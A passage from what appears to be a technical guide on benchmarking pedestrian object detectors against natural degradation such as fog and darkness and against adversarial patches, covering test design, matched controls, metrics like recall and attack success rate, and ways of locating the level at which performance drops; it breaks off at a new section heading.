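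Simulated scenes can also lower a detector's baseline scores. With no patch in the scene, Faster R-CNN's mAP ranged from 10 to 37 across the ten attack situations. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to differences between CARLA's images and the training photographs, and to labels that were often too detailed. Adding a patch changed the mAP by between −1.0 and +1.8 points, although they report that the patch always had a visible effect on the output. An average over every object in a street can hide detection errors on the few objects near a billboard.

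### A design to copy

A small benchmark for both kinds of test needs five kinds of condition:

- the unaltered scene
- each natural factor alone, at every level
- the attack alone, at every level
- the matched control alone, at the same sizes and places as the attack
- chosen combinations of natural factors and attack, each with its own matched control

For a patch, one good control is the optimised pattern cut into small blocks and shuffled, which keeps the area and colours but destroys most of the pattern. For a pixel attack, the control is random noise with the same perturbation budget. Several random versions are better than one, since a single shuffled pattern may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

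Suppose recall is 0.90 on the unaltered scene, 0.84 with the shuffled patch and 0.50 with the attack. Covering the pedestrian with an odd-looking square accounts for 0.06 of the 0.40 drop in recall, and the optimised arrangement accounts for the other 0.34.

Suppose there are five levels of lighting, four of occlusion and four of attack, counting zero as a level of each. A fully crossed design tests every combination, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 conditions, or cells. A one-at-a-time design changes a single factor and leaves the other two at zero, which makes 1 unaltered cell, 4 for lighting, 3 for occlusion and 3 for attack, or 11 in total.

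Every cell with an attack needs a matched control. This adds 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells to the crossed design, for a total of 140, and 3 cells to the smaller design, for a total of 14.

With 500 scenes and a pixel attack that takes 44 seconds per image, as OSFD does, the 3 attack cells of the smaller design take about 18 hours of computing time. The 60 attack cells of the crossed design take about 15 days if the attacker recomputes the attack for every condition. A printed patch takes much less computing time because the tester can optimise it once and reuse it, but the result then applies to an attacker who did not prepare for each condition.

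### What varying one factor at a time misses

The smaller design can't detect an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The table gives recall for three invented detectors:

| | Unaltered | Dusk alone | Patch alone | Dusk and patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Detector C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

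Testing one change at a time gives only the first three columns, where the detectors score the same. For A, the combined loss is the sum of 0.10 from dusk and 0.15 from the patch. For B, dusk makes the patch far more harmful. For C, dusk almost cancels the patch's effect, perhaps because camera noise destroys the fine detail of its pattern. If the criterion is a recall of 0.70, all three detectors pass each test alone, but A and B fail when dusk and the patch are combined.

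The drop level for an attack can shift in the same way. A detector might withstand a patch covering 8% of a pedestrian in daylight but only 2% at dusk. Adding more images to each of the 11 cells would not reveal this shift.

Some designs fall between 11 and 80 cells. Crossing every pair of factors while leaving the third at zero takes 44 cells and detects any interaction between two factors. The smallest useful addition to the 11-cell design tests the four combinations of one intermediate level of each factor: lighting with occlusion, lighting with attack, occlusion with attack, and all three. That makes 15 cells, or 21 with matched controls.

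These intermediate levels should lower recall without making detection fail outright. In AegisBench, no detector found anyone after a loss of 4.47 stops, so adding a patch at that level could not have lowered recall further.

### The order of the changes

Software that adds both natural variation and an adversarial attack to a photograph has to apply them in the order they would occur with a real camera. A patch on a jacket is part of the scene, so the software should paste it before adding fog, darkness and motion blur, which would affect the patch too. A pixel attack changes the finished image, so it comes last.

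Adding the fog before the patch can greatly exaggerate an attack. Suppose a patch has dark areas of brightness 0.1 and light areas of 0.9, the fog has brightness 0.8, and a quarter of the patch's light reaches the camera. If the software adds the fog after the patch, the areas become 0.625 and 0.825, and the contrast between them falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If it pastes the patch on top of the fog, the full contrast of 0.8 remains, and the patch stands out sharply against a faint pedestrian.

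A simulator gets this order right automatically for patches and painted textures. It also handles occlusion correctly, since a van in front of the pedestrian hides part of the patch too. With photographs, the tester has to paste the occluder over the patch and then record how much of the patch remains visible. At 60% occlusion, a patch on the stomach may be entirely hidden, so that cell would no longer test the attack.

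### Random seeds

The scene, the natural effect and the search for the attack can each involve chance. The scene and the natural effect should use the same seed in every cell. Otherwise, a pedestrian may walk behind a bus in the patched version but stay visible in the control, and part of the difference in recall would be due to the bus rather than the patch.

Using the same seed doesn't always produce the same traffic with and without the patch. If a program draws an extra random number when it loads the patch, every later random choice shifts. The tester can catch this by comparing the true boxes of the two versions, which should match exactly. The pixels should also match, apart from the patch and its shadows and reflections.

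The search for an attack, by contrast, should run several times with different seeds, because one run may find an unusually strong or weak pattern. When deciding how many images to optimise on, Nesti and colleagues repeated each optimisation ten times, with a new seed each time, and reported the spread. The tester keeps the most harmful pattern to estimate the worst case, or reports the average across runs to describe what a typical attacker achieves.

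### Separate scenes for making and testing an attack

A patch optimised on a set of images usually works better on those images than on new ones. An attacker who prints a patch in advance can't know the exact images the camera will record, so the tester should optimise the patch on one set of scenes and measure its effect on another.

The separation has to match the attack being tested. CARLA-GeAR uses the same billboard for both sets but different images of it. This suits an attacker who has chosen one billboard and prepared for it, and it doesn't show whether the patch would work in another street. A patch that people could wear anywhere needs new places, people and clothes in the test set. (A pixel attack computed separately for each image needs no such split, since its definition allows the attacker to see the image.)

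To keep the attacker's images separate from the test images, whole recordings, and preferably whole locations, should go to one set or the other. If a video is split by frame, with even frames going to the attacker and odd frames to the test, every test image has a near-copy in the attacker's set.

Defences need their own split between training and test data, and the final test should include patch types absent from the training data, because a defence trained on one type may recognise it and miss others. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) assembled 94 types of patch in 94,000 images and found that training on them improved existing defences by 15.09% in AP at an IoU of 0.5.

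A report should also give results for development and test data separately. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from the defence-testing toolkit Armory, does this and lists scores with and without an attack side by side. But for its overhead images, the development results come from software version 0.16.6 and the test results from version 0.16.1, so a small gap between them could come from the software.

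### Many images of few scenes

A benchmark can contain thousands of images but little independent evidence. A ten-second recording at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, but if the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

The 7,200 images per attack in *PADetBench* show 3 objects at 3 positions, so there are 9 combinations of object and position with 800 views each. A standard formula estimates how many independent images such a set is worth:

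effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of views per combination, and ρ is the correlation between results within a combination, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the 7,200 images give as much information as 7,200 / 80.9 = 89 independent images. The margin of error for a recall of 0.5 grows from about ±0.01 to about ±0.10.

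*PADetBench* reports no error bars, so it's hard to say which of the smaller differences between attacks would hold for other cars or streets. More weather conditions and angles would not help much, because they only add views of the same 9 combinations. For the same computing time, 300 positions with 24 views each would support a much broader conclusion.

When the fog and patch tests use the same scenes, the tester can compare their results pedestrian by pedestrian, which usually narrows the margin of error for the difference between them. The tester should still treat each scene, with all its frames and versions, as a single unit of analysis.

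### Toolkits with a shared interface

Two open-source toolkits cover natural variation and adversarial attack, so a tester doesn't have to write all of this software. Both work with MAITE, a set of conventions for how Python programs exchange datasets, models and metrics. All three belong to JATIC, a US Department of Defense programme for AI testing tools.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) produces natural variation. According to Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, it includes changes to the camera, such as focal length and aperture, and can alter datasets that follow MAITE's conventions. Kitware's *Welcome to NRTK’s documentation!* lists precision, recall, mAP and IoU among the measures for detection. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* recommends using a series of graded changes to find where performance begins to break down.

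Another program, checkmaite, can run NRTK. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* explains that a "perturber" makes one change, such as halving the brightness, while a "perturbation factory" generates a series of perturbers that differ in one or more settings. A factory that varies one setting can produce the levels of a response curve, and one that varies two settings of the same effect can produce a crossed design.

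HEART produces attacks and builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an older library of attacks and defences. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* sorts the attacks by whether they could be carried out physically, what type of change they make, and whether the attacker knows the model. IBM's *heart_library package* documents functions that convert datasets between the JATIC format and the Toolbox's. HEART's release notes, as copied in Safety CLI's *heart library*, mention tests for patch and laser attacks and an mAP metric added in version 0.4.0.

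In principle, a tester can therefore prepare the dataset and detector once, pass them to both toolkits and score all the outputs with one metric. MAITE makes the parts compatible, but the tester still has to choose the levels, create the matched controls and place the patch behind the fog. The tester should record those choices in a script that lists every cell, with its seeds, software versions and order of changes, so that someone else can render the same scenes.

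## Which metrics can score every condition alike?

Researchers who test fog usually report how much performance a detector keeps, while those who test attacks report how often the attack succeeds. These are the same measurement under one definition of success, but other definitions can give very different results for the same images.

### Relative drop and attack success

Let M₀ be a detector's score on the unaltered scenes and Mₖ its score at level k of some condition. The score can be recall, AP or any other metric for which higher is better.

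absolute drop = M₀ − Mₖ

relative drop = (M₀ − Mₖ) / M₀

If recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the absolute drop is 0.20 and the relative drop is 0.25.

To summarise many conditions in one number, Michaelis and colleagues use mean performance under corruption:

mPC = (1 / CS) × the sum of P(c, s) over all C corruptions and S severities.

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average of P(c, s), the AP under corruption c at severity s. With 15 corruptions at five severities, it averages 75 AP values. Dividing mPC by the AP on clean images gives relative performance under corruption (rPC), so 1 − rPC is the fraction of clean AP lost on average.

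For attacks, Lian and colleagues define the attack success rate as

ASR = 1 − M(attack) / M(clean).

The relative drop in a metric M under attack is (M(clean) − M(attack)) / M(clean). If M is recall at the same threshold in both the fog and attack tests, their curves can be plotted on the same axis without conversion.

Many papers define success differently. For example, suppose ten street images show four pedestrians each. A detector finds 36 of the 40 pedestrians without a patch and 27 with one. The 13 it misses with the patch are all four in one image, two in each of four other images, and one in a sixth.

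| What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Relative loss of recall | 1 − 27/36 = 25% |
| A pedestrian without a correct box | 13/40 = 32.5% |
| An image with at least one missed pedestrian | 6/10 = 60% |
| An image with every pedestrian missed | 1/10 = 10% |

The 32.5% includes four pedestrians whom the detector already missed without the patch. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this formula as the usual one in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, but they note that attack papers treat the detector's output on the clean image as the truth. The four missed pedestrians then aren't counted, and the result is 25% again, provided that the patch doesn't make the detector find anyone it had missed.

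Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one pedestrian disappears, because a car could hit that pedestrian. *DETOUR* (2026), which plants a hidden trigger in a detector, includes a measure that requires every object in the image to disappear. Other definitions ignore missed objects. For the photographs in APRICOT, *DisPatch* (2025) counts a success when the detector reports a false object on the patch with confidence over 0.3, even if it still detects every real object.

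Relative drop is a net figure. If a patch makes the detector miss 12 pedestrians it had found and find 3 it had missed, recall falls by only 9 pedestrians' worth. When both conditions use the same scenes, the tester can report the 12 losses and the 3 gains separately.

### When absolute and relative drop disagree

Michaelis and colleagues' 2019 results on COCO include a change in rank. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are backbones, the parts of detectors that extract image features.

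| Detector | AP, clean | mPC | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 46% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 35% |

Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 loses 17.6 points and Hybrid Task Cascade loses 17.9, so Faster R-CNN looks slightly more robust. But Hybrid Task Cascade looks much more robust relative to clean scores, because it loses 35% of its score (17.9/50.6) while Faster R-CNN loses 46% (17.6/38.5).

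When Michaelis and colleagues changed only the backbone of Faster R-CNN, each corruption except blur lowered AP by a roughly fixed number of points, regardless of the clean score. A fixed loss is a smaller share of a higher score, so the relative drop shrinks as clean performance improves. Hybrid Task Cascade's 35% may therefore be due more to its high clean score than to resistance to corruption. Absolute drop has the opposite bias, because a detector that finds little in clear air can lose only a few points.

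An operator choosing between the two should look first at the remaining performance, which is 32.7 against 20.9. (These detectors are old, but newer ones also degrade. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the mAP of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR fell steadily as corruption became more severe.)

### What average precision hides

AP covers every confidence threshold, so it can hide large differences at the one a deployed detector uses. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, YOLO11n, RT-DETR-L and YOLOv10n had nearly the same AP at an IoU of 0.5 (0.962, 0.951 and 0.950). At a confidence threshold of 0.05, however, RT-DETR-L had a recall of 0.970 but a precision of only 0.225, or about 3.5 false boxes for every correct one. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). YOLOv10n had the highest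 F1 at that threshold, 0.78, while RT-DETR-L's precision and recall give 0.36.

RT-DETR-L's false boxes barely lower its AP because most of them have low confidence. The evaluation software matches nearly all the apples before it reaches these boxes.

The comparison at 0.05 may still be unfair to RT-DETR-L, because that threshold is very low and a higher one would remove many of the false boxes. Detectors use the confidence scale differently, so a shared threshold doesn't treat them equally. *RipBench* avoids this problem by using a separate threshold for each detector, the one with the best F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall (R) more weight than precision (P).

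Recall can also be reported without a fixed confidence threshold. Lian and colleagues prefer average recall to AP because one minus recall is the share of objects missed. They describe the "50" in mAP50 and mAR50 as a confidence threshold of 0.5, but by convention it is the IoU requirement. The standard COCO software computes average recall from the top-scoring boxes in each image, usually up to 100, however low their confidence. A detector can therefore have a high average recall and still miss most of the same objects at the confidence threshold it uses on the road.

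### Freezing the operating point

The tester should choose each detector's threshold once, on clean validation images, and keep it for every fog level, attack and matched control. Picking a new threshold for each fog level would give the detector an advantage it wouldn't have on the road, where the fog level isn't known. Re-tuning for fog but not for the attack can also bias the comparison.

The main objection to a frozen threshold is that it can exaggerate a failure. If fog lowers every confidence score equally, correct pedestrian boxes can fall below the threshold even though the model still ranks them above the false ones.

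Reporting AP beside recall shows when this has happened. The table gives invented results for two detectors in the same fog, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | AP, clear | AP, fog | Recall, clear | Recall, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Detector B | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

As configured, both detectors miss 60% of the pedestrians in fog. Detector A would find most of the missed pedestrians with a lower threshold, but no threshold would restore B's original balance of recall and precision. In AegisBench, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also checked whether changing the threshold would recover the lost performance. Their frozen thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.99.

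Detector A's AP of 0.84 is a best case because it assumes a threshold chosen for this fog. To get that performance on the road, the system would have to recognise the fog and lower the threshold itself. If it used the lower threshold all the time, it would report more false detections in clear air.

### Missed, invented, misclassified and misplaced objects

AP can also fall without the detector missing anyone, because it combines several kinds of error. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, therefore reports the miss rate and the number of false boxes per image alongside mAP. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) measures success separately for patches that make the detector miss products, detect products that aren't there, or mistake one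 product for another.

Armory's *metrics package* defines four measures that suit natural conditions as well as attacks. Its default thresholds for IoU and confidence are both 0.5.

- The true positive rate is the share of real objects that have an accepted box with sufficient IoU and the right class.
- The misclassification rate is the share that have such a box with the wrong class.
- The disappearance rate is the remaining share, 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate.
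- Hallucinations are accepted boxes, counted per image, that don't overlap any real object enough.

According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, the CARLA evaluations use these general measures with adapted parameters. The table shows Armory's results for an undefended detector on 20 simulated street-level test images, with two patch attacks:

| | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
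| mAP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Disappearance rate | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hallucinations per image | 4.10 | 4.80 | 42.55 |

Adversarial Patch looks far more harmful by mAP, with a relative drop of 52% against 9%. The relative drops in true positive rate are closer, at 30% and 21%. Much of the gap in mAP probably comes from the roughly 38 extra false boxes per image. Those could make a car brake unnecessarily, which is a different danger from missing a pedestrian.

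Robust DPatch also doubled the disappearance rate while barely changing mAP. It may have pushed many correct boxes just below the confidence threshold, as in the fog example. Small differences in the table are weak evidence because the test used only 20 images.

The separate measures can also show that a defence has reduced one kind of error while increasing another. On Armory's overhead development set, which also has 20 images, a defence reduced hallucinations under Robust DPatch from 16.9 to 9.0 per image. But the disappearance rate under attack rose from 0.40 to 0.52, and the true positive rate without any attack fell from 0.68 to 0.54. The relative drop in mAP was 34% without the defence and 32% with it, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the defence had helped slightly.

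Armory's definitions have no category for misplaced boxes. If a box has the right class but an IoU of 0.4 with the pedestrian, the pedestrian counts as a disappearance and the box as a hallucination. A tester can separate misplaced boxes from invented ones by adding a looser IoU limit of, say, 0.1. A box of the right class then counts as misplaced if its IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5, and as invented if it is below 0.1. A second box that closely fits a pedestrian who is already detected isn't a hallucination under Armory's definition, but AP counts it as a false positive.

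The software also computes the rates for each image and then averages them. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all nine in another, the average disappearance rate is 50%, although the detector missed only one person in ten. To get the share of people missed, a tester needs to add up the counts over all images before dividing.

### Sudden falls caused by the IoU cutoff

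A fixed IoU cutoff can make a gradual loss of accuracy look sudden. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest, 2026) demonstrates this with outlines of biological cells. In one artificial example, increasing the radius of a predicted circle from 169 to 170 pixels took its IoU past 0.5 and raised the score the paper calls AP@50 from 0 to 1.

They also damaged correct cell outlines in nine steps. When each step removed the outermost layer of pixels, AP@50 stayed high, then fell sharply as most cells dropped below the cutoff, and levelled off when only the largest cells still matched. They calculated AP@50 as true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives, not as the area under a precision-recall curve. The cutoff still has the same effect on boxes.

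Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, and each level of blur moves the predicted box another 3 pixels sideways without changing its size. After a shift of s pixels, the IoU is (40 − s) / (40 + s).

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in pixels | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Hit at IoU 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
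| Hit at IoU 0.75 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The box moves by the same amount at every level, but the detection fails at level 5 with one cutoff and at level 2 with the other. If all pedestrians were this size, recall would fall from 1 to 0 in one step. In real scenes, the fall is more gradual because the same shift reduces IoU more for a distant, narrower pedestrian.

Stillwagon and colleagues propose a score with no cutoff. It matches predicted and true outlines one to one, then divides the area of overlap between the matched pairs by the total area that either set covers. The score fell smoothly in all their damage tests. It would be a poor replacement for recall in street scenes because a nearby pedestrian with 16 times the area of a distant one would count 16 times as much. It also assumes that predicted outlines don't overlap, but boxes around pedestrians often do.

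Attacks can also exploit the cutoff. Cao and colleagues show patches that break one box into several smaller ones or shrink it to the upper body. In their examples, mAP drops to nearly zero although every person is still at least partly detected, and they argue that a car would still brake. Their measure therefore requires that no predicted box touches the pedestrian.

The choice of measure can change which attack looks stronger. They computed and tested both their patch and an older one, T-SEA, on the detector YOLOv3-tiny. Their patch scored higher on the usual success rate (92.1% to 85.3%), but T-SEA scored higher on their stricter measure (80.1% to 75.3%). The stricter measure also counts images instead of people, so the reversal can't be attributed to the overlap rule alone. Requiring zero overlap is also less reliable in a crowd, because a box around one person may touch a neighbour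 whom the detector has missed.

A simpler solution is to report recall at IoUs of both 0.5 and 0.1. In the blur example, the box could move 32 pixels before it failed at 0.1. If recall falls at 0.5 but not at 0.1, the detector is misplacing its boxes, whereas if both fall together, it is missing pedestrians.

### Averages and worst cases over conditions

An average such as mPC can give two detectors the same score even when one of them fails in some condition. Suppose detector A has a recall of 0.70 in each of five conditions, while B has 0.85 in four of them and 0.10 at night. Both average 0.70. B is the better choice for a camera that runs only in daylight, but it is dangerous for one that also runs at night because it misses 90% of objects then.

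mPC gives each corruption and each severity equal weight, which rarely matches how often they occur. An operator who expects darkness 40% of the time and each other condition 15% of the time would calculate 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B. The weights should appear beside the average, along with the worst condition and its score.

A high overall figure can also hide a large error when testers validate a method. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions to view a fixed patch from new positions. It compared the patch's success rates in these reconstructions with those in photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. Overall agreement with the photographs was 99.3% for the reconstructions and 93.5% for a simpler method that pastes a transformed patch into the image. Yet for close views from an oblique angle, the simpler method could predict high success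 where the printed patch almost never worked. *AdvScene* therefore reports attack success separately for ranges of distance and viewing angle.

The lowest of 15 measured recalls is usually a little lower than the true worst recall, because the lowest-scoring condition tends to be one whose measured recall also came out low by chance. This effect grows with the number of conditions tested. Measuring the worst condition again on fresh scenes gives a fairer estimate.

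### The minimum to report

For every level of every condition, including level zero and the matched controls, a report should give:

- recall at the frozen operating point, with the threshold, the rule used to choose it and the IoU cutoff
- AP on the same images
- false boxes per image and the share of objects with the wrong class
- recall at a looser IoU cutoff, such as 0.1
- the number of scenes, real objects and accepted boxes behind these figures

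Summaries over conditions should give the average and its weights, and name the worst condition. Readers can calculate absolute drop, relative drop and attack success from the scores, but they can't recover the scores from a drop alone.

The raw counts matter most where detection fails completely. *Zephyron* plans to report them because a ratio with a zero denominator is undefined. If a detector accepts no boxes in the darkest images, its recall is 0 but its precision is 0/0, and software that reports the precision as 0 or 1 is misleading.

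## At which level does average performance drop?

A response curve gives one score per level, and the tester still has to decide which level counts as the drop. Suppose a detector looks for the same 400 pedestrians at six levels of light, with its confidence threshold frozen. The numbers are invented:

| Stops of light lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 360 | 352 | 320 | 220 | 80 | 12 |
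| Recall | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Fall since the previous level | | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Four reasonable criteria put the drop in four different places:

| Criterion | Drop level | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First statistically clear loss | 2 stops | What is the mildest darkness shown to do any harm? |
| Recall below a required 0.70 | 2.4 stops | How dark can it get before the detector is too poor for its job? |
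| Half of clean recall | 3.3 stops | How much darkness removes half of the detector's performance? |
| Steepest fall | Between 3 and 4 stops | Where does a small change in light matter most? |

The scene has a quarter of its light left at 2 stops and about a tenth at 3.3 stops, so a report that gives only the level at which detection drops could badly mislead an operator.

### How each criterion works

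At 1 stop below full light, the detector finds 8 fewer pedestrians. Because the pedestrians are the same at both levels, the tester can count individual changes. Suppose the detector misses 14 people it had found and finds 6 it had missed. If the darkness made no difference, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. The loss therefore isn't clear by the usual 5% standard. At 2 stops, suppose there are 46 losses and 6 gains. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 million trials, so the first clear loss is at 2 stops.

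This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it needs the result for each pedestrian. If the net drop of 8 detected pedestrians at 1 stop had come from 8 losses and no gains, the probability would have been 0.8% and the drop level would have been 1 stop, even though recall would have been the same.

The answer also depends on the size of the test. With the same recalls and about the same proportions of losses and gains, the first clear loss would appear at 3 stops in a test with 40 pedestrians and at 1 stop in a test with 4,000. A bigger test therefore makes the detector look more fragile, so this criterion is a poor safety limit, though it is useful for showing that a condition has an effect.

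**Required score.** Recall is 0.80 at 2 stops and 0.55 at 3 stops, so it crosses 0.70 somewhere between them. A straight line between the two points gives

2 + (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.55) = 2 + 0.10/0.25 = 2.4 stops.

An operator can act on this number if the 0.70 threshold is based on the task, for example on how many missed pedestrians the rest of the system can tolerate. A detector with a recall of 0.68 on clean images is already below the threshold at level zero.

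**Half of clean performance.** Half of 0.90 is 0.45, which lies between the recalls at 3 and 4 stops:

3 + (0.55 − 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.20) = 3 + 0.10/0.35 = 3.3 stops.

This criterion can be used without a requirement from the operator, but it can make weak detectors look robust. Suppose a second detector has a recall of 0.30 in full light and 0.15 at 4 stops. Its drop level is 4 stops, so it looks more robust than the first detector, even though it finds 60 pedestrians at that level and the first detector finds 80.

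The largest fall in average performance between neighbouring levels is 0.35, from 3 to 4 stops. The data don't show where between those two levels performance falls most steeply.

Uneven spacing can put the steepest fall in the wrong place. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added fog at ten levels to videos of drones and tested a YOLOv5 detector on identical frames. Their fog coefficient runs from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, so the first step, from clear air to 0.05, is five times as wide as the others. They found that most of the loss came in light to moderate fog and that mAP at the thickest level was 96% below its value in clear air. A tester looking for the steepest fall in such data should divide each fall by the width of its step. Even then, the scale can't show where the loss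 begins between 0 and 0.05. (The coefficient can't be converted to a visibility in metres either, because the fog is simply thicker towards the centre of the image.)

A curve can also cross a criterion more than once, because the steady decline reported in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* doesn't hold for every corruption. The tester should say in advance whether the drop level is the first crossing, which is the cautious choice, or the level after which performance stays below the criterion.

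### Curves and thresholds from psychophysics

Psychophysicists, who study how people's responses depend on measured stimuli, have long estimated thresholds from such curves. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) applied psychophysical methods to five image classifiers from 2012 to 2014. They altered images in up to 200 steps per condition and plotted accuracy against the strength of the change. The result, which they call an item-response curve, is the same kind of graph as a detector's response curve.

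The steps were logarithmic, with the finest spacing near the unaltered image. Each point came from about 1,000 images, one per class, in the tests with photographs, but from only 40 in the tests with rendered objects. At an accuracy of 0.5, 40 images give a margin of error of about ±0.15. RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed the curves with a moving average over 15 levels, which makes them easier to read but spreads a sudden drop over neighbouring levels.

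For each class, they started from the view to which the classifier gave its strongest correct response, so that any change could only weaken that response. Different classifiers could therefore start from different images rather than a shared scene. The choice also leaves out harder images, where a small change might cause an error, so the resulting thresholds probably overstate how much change a classifier can take on ordinary images.

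The curves showed that the classifiers' accuracy at naming the object fell rapidly as contrast increased but stayed fairly stable as it decreased, until very little contrast was left. An average would have hidden this difference. A factor that can change in two directions therefore needs a drop level for each direction.

#### Why the area is a poor summary

RichardWebster and colleagues compared different kinds of change by calculating the area under each curve, scaled so that perfect performance gives 1. Calculating the area requires no assumption about the curve's shape. But they warn that for a quantity with no natural maximum, such as blur, the area depends on the highest level the experimenter chose to test.

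In the darkness example, the result depends heavily on the range tested, even though the detector and its drop levels stay the same. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the range gives 0.58 for the full range of 0 to 5 stops. Testing only up to 3 stops would have given 0.80. Testing up to 10 stops would have given 0.29 if the detector had found nobody from 6 stops onwards.

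#### Fitting a logistic curve

Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, replaced the area with a fitted curve for this reason. Re-identification models recognise the same pedestrian in images from different cameras or times. Nicholson altered the image of the person to be found, for example by blurring or partly covering it, and recorded how often the model's best match was the right person. He then fitted

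y = c / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + y₀.

- y is the score, and x is the strength of the alteration.
- y₀ is the floor, the score that remains under a very strong alteration.
- c is the height of the curve above that floor, so the ceiling is y₀ + c.
- k sets the steepness. It's negative when the score falls as x grows.
- x₀ is the midpoint, where the score is halfway between ceiling and floor. Nicholson uses it as the threshold.

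A least-squares fit uses the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured points. If the score is already near zero at the strongest level, adding further levels with near-zero scores should barely move x₀ but would reduce the average area.

For the darkness example, c = 0.90, k = −1.7, x₀ = 3.27 and y₀ = 0 give recalls of 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05, very close to the invented data. The midpoint, x₀, agrees with the 3.3 stops found by drawing a straight line. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so the fit places the steepest drop at a single value instead of somewhere between 3 and 4 stops. That value depends on the assumed shape of the curve, though, because the data include no recalls between those two levels.

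The straight line between 2 and 3 stops crosses 0.70 at 2.4 stops. The fitted curve lies above the line there, so it crosses at 2.5. With levels one stop apart, choosing a curve over a line changes the answer by about 0.1 stops.

Nicholson describes x₀ as the alteration strength at which a model keeps half its original accuracy. That holds only if the floor is near zero and the score on unaltered images is near the ceiling. With a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.90, the midpoint score is 0.60, or two thirds of the original. Nicholson also calls lower thresholds more robust in one sentence of the thesis, which looks like a mistake, since a model with a higher threshold withstands stronger alteration.

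Some of the least accurate models had thresholds that made them look very robust, and Nicholson recommends reading the threshold together with the original accuracy. The order of the models could also change along the curve, which a single threshold can't show. For example, on a dataset recorded from cars, the OSNet models started ahead but fell behind two other models once the images were cropped by somewhere between 10% and 20% to imitate bad detection boxes.

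#### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

*The Whole Warps the Parts* (2026), a study of how people judge sizes in charts, uses a slightly different curve, with separate parameters for the lower and upper limits and restrictions on their range. This allows for lapses, the errors that people make even on easy questions. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in full light needs the same allowance. If the tester fixes the upper limit at 1, the curve starts too high, which may shift the midpoint.

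The lowest score expected on a test also matters. In one of PsyPhy's tasks, the classifier had to choose which of two images matched a third, so an accuracy of 0.5, half of perfect, was no better than chance. Recall at a fixed threshold can fall to zero in complete darkness, but it can level off above zero if large pedestrians are still easy to find at the strongest level tested.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked models that accept images and text whether they could see a pattern, and fitted

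P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β).

Here c is the contrast, α is the contrast at which the model answers "yes" 63% of the time, and β is the steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which it answers "yes" 50% of the time. Each condition had only ten presentations, so each measured proportion of "yes" answers could change only in steps of 0.1, and a smooth line through such points can look more certain than it is.

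A tester should therefore check the curve's fit before quoting a threshold. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) checks it using the deviance, which compares the fitted curve with a model that passes through every point exactly. A lower deviance means a better fit. A clean image and five levels give only six points for a curve with four parameters, which leaves little data to show that the curve has the wrong shape. If the fit is poor, straight lines between measured levels are safer.

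### A drop level in metres

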